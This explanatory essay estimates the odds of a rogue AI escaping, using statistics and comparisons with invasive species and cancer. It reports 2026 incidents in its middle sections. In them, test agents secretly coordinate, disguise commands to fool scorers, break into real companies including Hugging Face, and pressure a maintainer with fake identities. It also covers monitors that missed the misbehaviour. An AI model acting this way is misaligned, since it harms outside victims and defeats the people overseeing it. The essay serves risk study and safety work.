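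They then look at how the worst query in a sample gets worse as the sample grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, predicts that if p is the probability for the worst of n queries, −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n. This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the number of zeros in the odds by the same proportion.

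In the made-up example below, the number of zeros shrinks by a third each time.

| Queries in the sample | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 60 |

A developer would almost certainly see nothing wrong in the answers to the first 1,000 queries, but could measure the probabilities, see the trend and extend it. Jones and colleagues did this for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

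A tenfold error is small for a forecast of this kind, but it can still leave open whether a serious failure is likely. If the forecast is 0.1 serious failures, the chance of at least one is about 10%. If the true figure is ten times lower, the chance is 1%, and if it is ten times higher, 63%.

The test queries also have to resemble the ones the model will get in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admits that before July 2026 it had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within its scope. Several of the models attacked real companies in that situation. Extrapolating from the earlier tests would not have covered it, because none of them included such a case.

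Nor does a forecast built from single queries allow for agents that influence each other, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Greenblatt, who investigated the incident with two METR researchers, reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw, which was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs.

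Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents eventually did so. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any task. They held back from submitting these answers because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the answers would have passed.

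About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of machines, and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents got well beyond their permitted environment and staged the attack through an outside cloud computer they had broken into, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers to run. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, and the attack began to fade. The investigators think some outside process ended the runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

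OpenAI had already removed one message board. Agents in training had begun leaving notes in the package store in May, and on June 26 other agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity took the store offline. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and restarted its tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

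OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the earlier board existed. It had removed the messages, but the agents still tended to look for them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had also got deeper into OpenAI's own systems.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents it found, and a wider search found a fourth. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret data. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected.

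| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | All four runs recognised that the company was real, and none stopped for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database | The package site's own security systems removed the package after about an hour |
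| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic found the transcript months later |

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, because their operators had left access open.

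In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded instead that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but went on attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous.

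The same kind of rerun makes the one good outcome look less reassuring. The internal research model stopped its attack in the original run, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript, it usually carried on. If Anthropic had seen only the original run, it might reasonably have thought the model could be relied on to stop.

### A test that deliberately allowed internet access

The third case is from AISI, which gave seven models a security challenge in 122 runs. It deliberately left them connected to the internet to measure what they could do with the tools a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* records 10 runs in which an agent took action against real people or organisations without permission. One involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine involved Mythos 5.

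In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after this behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI warns that in several cases the model nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance prevented it.

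Only this incident has a clear count of runs for each model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in 1 of 35 runs, or 3%. The other five models never did in 44 combined runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

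This ranking would have been hard to predict from earlier cheating tests. In AISI's July figures, both Claude models cheated less often than any of the three GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is loose because those figures did not include Mythos 5 and the tasks were different. Still, it suggests that a model's rate in one test can be a poor guide to its rate in another, or to the rate of a closely related model.

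### Out of how many runs

The incidents give very different rates depending on which runs we count.

| What we count | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million attacked real systems | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's security runs that might have had internet access | 6 of 141,006 attacked real systems | 1 in 23,500 |
| All runs in AISI's test | 10 of 122 acted against real targets | 1 in 12 |
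| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 acted against real targets | 1 in 5 |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated version of its incident | Took a severely harmful action | About 4 in 5 |
| OpenAI agents already on the message board before the attack | More than 90% of 533 joined it | More than 9 in 10 |

Nearly all of the 481 million transcripts came from agents that had no reason or no opportunity to attack anyone. Dividing by all of them understates how often agents attack when they have both, just as including red blood cells, which can't become cancerous, would understate the cancer rate among cells that can. The simulated test has the opposite problem, because it recreates the conditions in which Mythos 5 had already misbehaved. The most useful figure would be the share of runs that led to an attack, counting only those in which the agent had an open connection and could not reach its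 intended target. Neither of Anthropic's totals gives the number of such runs.

In the simulated test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They took that action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how far the improvement would carry over to a real network.

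In OpenAI's case, unlike Anthropic's, the number of attackers is clearer than the number of agents launched. If "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 90,000, about 1% to 4% of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. We don't know how many agents OpenAI started on each model, so we can't say which model's agents were more likely to join the attack.

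The counts of incidents are probably too low as well. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January, and the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Its wider search found all four known incidents again, but this is only mildly reassuring because a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time.

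A failed plant introduction may leave no record, but AI agents can also interfere with the records. About 7% of the transcripts that Greenblatt's team examined contained commands the agents had disguised as other commands. The disguised commands the team found were small, obvious tests, and more careful tampering would have been harder to spot. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

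It is also debatable whether any of these agents were rogue. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, and AISI and OpenAI likewise attribute the behaviour to agents trying to complete or pass a test. The agents used forbidden means to reach a goal that someone had given them. The incidents include no clear case of an agent with goals of its own, but several hundred cases count as rogue if the term covers any agent whose operators would have stopped it had they known.

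### Agents that fail together

The several hundred cases were not independent events, because one agent's discovery changed the odds for the others. On the OpenAI message board, about 20% of agents were taking part in the attack until one of them confirmed a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, participation rose to more than 90%.

The agents also divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of them. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks to give the others information, and "recruiters" pressed agents that were low on computing budget to volunteer. In a count of individual successes, those volunteers would appear as failures, although they may have improved the other agents' odds.

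The group of agents never found a general way to cheat the test during the period that Greenblatt's team studied. The team also couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. But the team thinks the agents reached several milestones together that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have.

AISI saw a smaller version of the same thing. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent, so the range of 11% to 35% is too narrow.

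The agents in Anthropic's case never communicated with each other, but their runs had causes in common. One outside partner built all of the tests, and four of the seven runs hit the same company because of the same coincidence of names. All three organisations also described tasks that were impossible or apparently impossible. A cautious analyst might count the 700 OpenAI agents as one event and the four Opus 4.7 runs as another, which would leave only a handful of observations from one year.

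Using models from several companies may not remove the link. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated versions of AISI's test, Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

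The link can extend to the systems meant to catch the agents. Greenblatt's team had too many transcripts to read, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million of Claude's own transcripts. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this kind of behaviour reliably.

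### What has kept the harm small

No agent in these three cases showed that it could survive a determined effort to remove it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled partly from METR's own tests, reaches a similar conclusion about other agents. Some incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need to start a minimal rogue deployment, but keeping one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond the abilities METR had observed. The list includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. It can't supply a rate either, because it is a selection of incidents without a total number of runs to compare them with.

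The failures had different causes. A person rejected the malicious code, an automated system removed the malicious package, one model stopped by itself, and OpenAI's runs ended for reasons nobody has explained. Only some of these are defences people could count on next time. It took from three days at AISI to months in some of Anthropic's incidents for anyone to notice, and an agent better at looking after itself could have used those months.

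METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

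That reason won't hold for long, because a p that is low only because agents can't do much will rise with every more capable model. Good defences can keep p low as models improve, if they keep up. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

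## Whether the biological rates carry over to AI

People who compare rogue AI with living things draw opposite conclusions. In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, published in TIME after the attack on Hugging Face, Perrigo (2026) recommended invasive species as a guide to the risks of an AI escape. The philosopher Maarten Boudry instead compares escaped AIs to parasites and computer viruses, and concludes that they would not be the end of the world.

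### Why one success might be enough

*Precedents for the unprecedented* compares island invaders to human conquerors. Francisco Pizarro took the Inca Empire with a few hundred men by capturing its emperor during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population. The snakes on Guam also started in small numbers, but they had a local advantage and reproduced quickly. The number of newcomers hardly matters if they are far more capable than everything around them.

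The essay also compares a rogue AI to a tumour, which gets the body to grow blood vessels that feed it and evades or suppresses the immune system. An AI might likewise seize computers and electricity and weaken human oversight, because these steps help with almost any goal.

These examples show that a small group can win, but not how often one does, because the essay collects only cases that ended in serious harm. To estimate a rate, we would also need to count the expeditions that sank or starved.

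Bengio describes how a rogue AI could be released deliberately. If a recipe for one becomes public, one or a few people who want to destroy humanity could be enough. Bengio contrasts this with a nuclear bomb, which takes huge amounts of money and expertise and destroys only a city or region. The AI would also have better odds after a deliberate release, since someone could give it money, computers and instructions. The nearest biological case is the release of insects to control pests, and these insects succeed more often than the tens rule implies. A success rate based on accidental escapes would therefore be too low for deliberate releases.

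### Why most might be contained

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry distinguishes domesticated AIs from feral ones. Developers and customers decide which AIs get copied and, like dog breeders, favour obedient ones. Boudry argues that a drive to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of reproduction without human supervision. Chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

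Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually and thinks it would be very hard to remove them all. People have not eradicated computer viruses either, but for decades new viruses have given their makers an advantage only until defenders caught up, long before the viruses infected every computer. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the damage from cybercrime and malicious software at trillions of dollars a year, but calls it largely manageable.

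Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect ordinary defences to achieve a lot. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people should put most safeguards outside the AI model, and that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" leads to a similar view. The assumption is that people with trustworthy AIs can copy whatever a rogue AI might do to gain influence, so each side's influence should roughly match its share of resources. Rogue AIs with 1% of the world's computing power would end up with about 1% of the influence. The assumption holds only if people have AIs they can trust and are willing to use them. In the Washington scenario exercise, the players had unplugged all the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one. A rogue AI could also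 use methods its opponents would refuse to copy, such as threatening hospitals.

The record of computer viruses is evidence that containment can work, but people wrote those viruses, and the viruses could not plan. The record would be less reassuring about an AI that could study the defences and rewrite its own attack.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that AI systems have only narrow, programmed goals and no urge to preserve themselves. The known incidents mostly fit that description, yet OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a smaller case in which an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it used a flaw in the booking system to remove a stranger from the list. So Boudry may be right that few AIs will try to spread for their own sake, but others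 can still do damage while pursuing someone else's goal.

### What evolution would change

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, made the biological comparison in detail in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AIs that spread better become more common whether or not anyone wants them. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

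One example is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how some programs evolved into parasites, which skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. The neighbours then evolved resistance.

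TechRadar's headline about this research, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the comparison in quotation marks, but the article attributes the quoted words to nobody. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* instead compares evolving AI to bacteria and pests that evolve resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. This comparison concerns what happens after people start trying to control the AI. Unless their control is perfect, it will favour whatever can escape it.

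Suppose a million copies of a rogue AI are running, and 1 in 10,000 is of an unusual kind. Each time defenders use their removal tool, it removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the unusual ones.

| Times defenders have used the tool | Ordinary copies left | Unusual copies left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 or 13 |

The tool has removed almost everything, but more than nine in ten survivors are the unusual kind. If they multiply, each use of the tool will remove only about half of the new population.

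But they may not be able to multiply. If this AI spreads only by collaborating in large groups, a dozen copies could be well below the critical population and would probably die out. Crawley and Tanaka note that researchers have studied similar thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited species. Against such an AI, defenders would do best to remove as many copies as possible at once, before the resistant ones could rebuild their numbers.

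Resistance can evolve only if copies differ in ways they pass on. Exact copies of a model's weights don't differ, but running agents can have different instructions, memories and tools. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking AI systems for five properties:

- whether they can start new copies without help
- whether changes to their prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later copies
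- whether they have ways to produce new variants
- whether some variants do better than others, for example by earning more or evading controls
- whether they can reach the outside world, for example through web browsers or cloud computers

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich agree with the biologists in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, but disagree about how close this is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that in tests AI systems have already copied themselves to other computers without authorisation. They want governments to act now because the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but objects to a general rule of precaution because it tends to ignore the benefits people would give up.

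Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection could favour dangerous AIs even if none escape, because competition among companies and militaries may reward AIs that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich reply that the market mostly rewards obedience. Both pressures could exist at once, since a customer may want an agent that follows instructions and also finishes the job by any means.

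### How AI agents differ from cells and species

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people misuse most analogies for AI risk and should examine the details of AI systems directly. The dispute over evolvable AI supports him, because both sides argue from evolution but disagree about how worried to be. A biological rate is still useful if we know whether it is likely to be too high or too low for AI.

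Animals' defences against cancer evolved over a very long time, while safeguards for AI agents are only a few years old. A rogue agent should therefore have much better odds than a cell's 1 in 73 trillion. The invasion rates need less correction, because an island's birds have usually had no chance to adapt to a newly introduced snake either.

Developers can improve their safeguards on purpose instead of waiting for selection to do it. But Müller and colleagues warn that developers will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry replies, correctly, that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes. However, a breeder who misses a rare fault gets one bad litter, whereas an AI developer who misses one could ship it to millions of customers.

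Copies of one model share its flaws, which can help defenders. One signature might be enough to detect every copy. A company can also withdraw a model from all of its own servers at once, whereas no one can do the same with the snakes on Guam.

This lowers the odds of success most where one company controls the computers, and much less where anyone can download the model. One flaw in a popular program could also expose millions of machines to the same attack.

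**Learning from failure.** Unlike seeds, AI agents can study why earlier attempts failed. Bengio points out that copies could pool their experience over fast networks. The three possibilities below assume that an AI's first escape attempt has a 1% chance of success.

| After each failed attempt | Chance of at least one success in 30 attempts |
|---|---|
| The odds stay the same | 26% |
| The AI learns, and its next chance is a tenth higher | 82% |
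| Defenders learn, and its next chance is a tenth lower | 9% |

In the last case, the total chance stays below 10% even if the attempts never stop. We can infer little from the number of attempts unless we also know which side learns more from each one.

An AI could behave well until its chances of success improved, while a beetle released in a cold field has to try to survive there. If capable AIs waited and careless ones didn't, the record would consist mostly of careless attempts, and the success rate would look too low. This worry is theoretical so far, because no known incident clearly involves an AI waiting for better odds.

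The brown tree snake is much the same animal it was in 1950, so old records of its introductions are still useful. AI agents can change greatly in a year, which makes old success rates unreliable. If the success rate doubled every four months, an estimate from a year ago would be too low by a factor of eight. Better defences could make an old estimate too high.

**AI defenders.** Boudry expects people to use docile AIs to hunt down feral ones. That should lower a rogue AI's odds of success if the defenders are as capable as the rogues and don't share their faults. A defender built on the same model as the attacker may agree with it, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it reviewed the attack on Hugging Face.

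**Dependence on people.** An AI needs computers that people own, power and repair, whereas a snake can live on what it finds in the forest. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that if all else had failed, someone could have found the machines running OpenAI's agents and physically intervened. Dependence on people lowers an AI's odds of long-term survival, though less so if it can pay for computers or spread across machines belonging to many owners who don't know it is there.

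### Whether society is more like an ecosystem or a body

Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory. People could survive many successful rogue AIs if society is like an ecosystem, but a single one could be fatal if society is like a body.

But as with transmissible cancers, biologists rarely see the hosts that died out. An ecosystem can also survive the loss of many of its species, as on Guam. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues give the much larger example of cyanobacteria, the microbes that began producing oxygen through photosynthesis. Their oxygen changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms that couldn't tolerate it, although life as a whole continued.

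People would be one species in the ecosystem, and perhaps no longer the most capable. Boudry concedes that humans drove several large animals extinct, but argues that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs rather than with less intelligent animals. That is reassuring only to the extent that domesticated AIs can compete successfully with feral ones.

Society resembles an ecosystem when damage stays local and the unaffected parts can carry on without help. For example, a power cut caused by a snake on Guam doesn't affect the power supply in Hawaii. It resembles a body when everyone depends on the same few systems, such as a national power grid, a payment network or a handful of cloud companies. The kind of attack also matters, because people can recover from stolen passwords one company at a time, but a pandemic that an AI helped to start could reach every country.

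So society can resemble an ecosystem for one threat and a body for another, and people can change which one it resembles. For example, a hospital that keeps paper records and can run on its own generators is less likely to fail when everything else does.

How dangerous shared causes are depends on whether society is more like a body or an ecosystem. Suppose 300 rogue agents each have a 1% chance of success, so that three are expected to succeed. One success is fatal in a society like a body, but suppose it takes ten in a society like an ecosystem.

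| | Chance of disaster if agents are independent | Chance of disaster if all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Body: one success is fatal | 95% | 1% |
| Ecosystem: ten successes are fatal | 0.1% | 1% |

If the agents are independent, disaster is nearly certain in the body and very unlikely in the ecosystem. If they all succeed or fail together, the risk is 1% in both. Variety among AI models would therefore protect an ecosystem but endanger a body, as long as p stayed the same. However, a society that uses one model for everything also becomes more like a body.

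### Using a biological rate as a first guess

Where there are no data on AI, a biological rate can serve as a prior, a starting estimate that we adjust as evidence arrives. Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a rogue AI running on strangers' computers will still be running after a month of people trying to remove it. The closest biological step is establishment. The 25% rule for plants and invertebrates gives a reasonable first guess, while the tens rule would give 10% and the rule for vertebrates 50%.

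The cancer rate would be a poor estimate of a rogue AI's odds of success. It covers the whole path from an ordinary cell to a diagnosed tumour, and a rogue AI has already got through the early stages. Putting the odds at 1 in 73 trillion would also require far more confidence that the AI will fail than the comparison justifies.

Because the match between species and AIs is loose, the first guess should carry little weight. Let it count as much as four observed cases. If the starting rate is r, and s of the next m AI cases succeed, the new estimate is

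(4r + s) / (4 + m)

With a starting rate of 25%, this treats any rate from about 1% to 71% as plausible before there is any AI data. The table shows how the estimate changes.

| AI cases observed | Starting from 10% | Starting from 25% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 cases, 1 success | 5.8% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 100 cases, 5 successes | 5.2% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| 100 cases, no successes | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

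After 20 cases, the AI data count for five times as much as the biology. After 100 cases with five successes, the choice of biological rule hardly affects the estimate. If all 100 fail, the three estimates are low but still differ by a factor of five, because failures alone aren't enough to determine how small the chance of success is.

The cases used to estimate a success rate have to be reasonably independent, so a thousand copies of one model that escape through the same flaw should count as close to one case. Otherwise, one lucky or unlucky escape would dominate the estimate.

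In October 2026, m was still zero. Sourbut wrote that break-ins and breakouts had already happened, but that full escape was hypothetical. The attack on Hugging Face can't count as a failure to establish, because the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers. So nothing better has yet replaced the loose biological guess for this step.

Once cases arrive, they will soon go out of date. Suppose each new generation of models brings ten independent cases, and we halve the weight of all earlier cases each time. The total weight of the AI data can then never exceed 20, the sum of 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on. So even if every attempt fails, an estimate that started at 25% will never fall below 1/24, or about 4%.

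Knowing why attempts fail could justify a lower estimate. Ten failures are stronger evidence if investigators find that the same reliable barrier stopped all of them and that newer models can't get past it either. Developers could look for such barriers by releasing agents into a closed network where a team is trying to remove them, and repeating the test with each new model. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record which prompts, memories, tools and model versions each agent inherited. With those records, investigators could tell whether ten escapes were independent or repeats of the same case.
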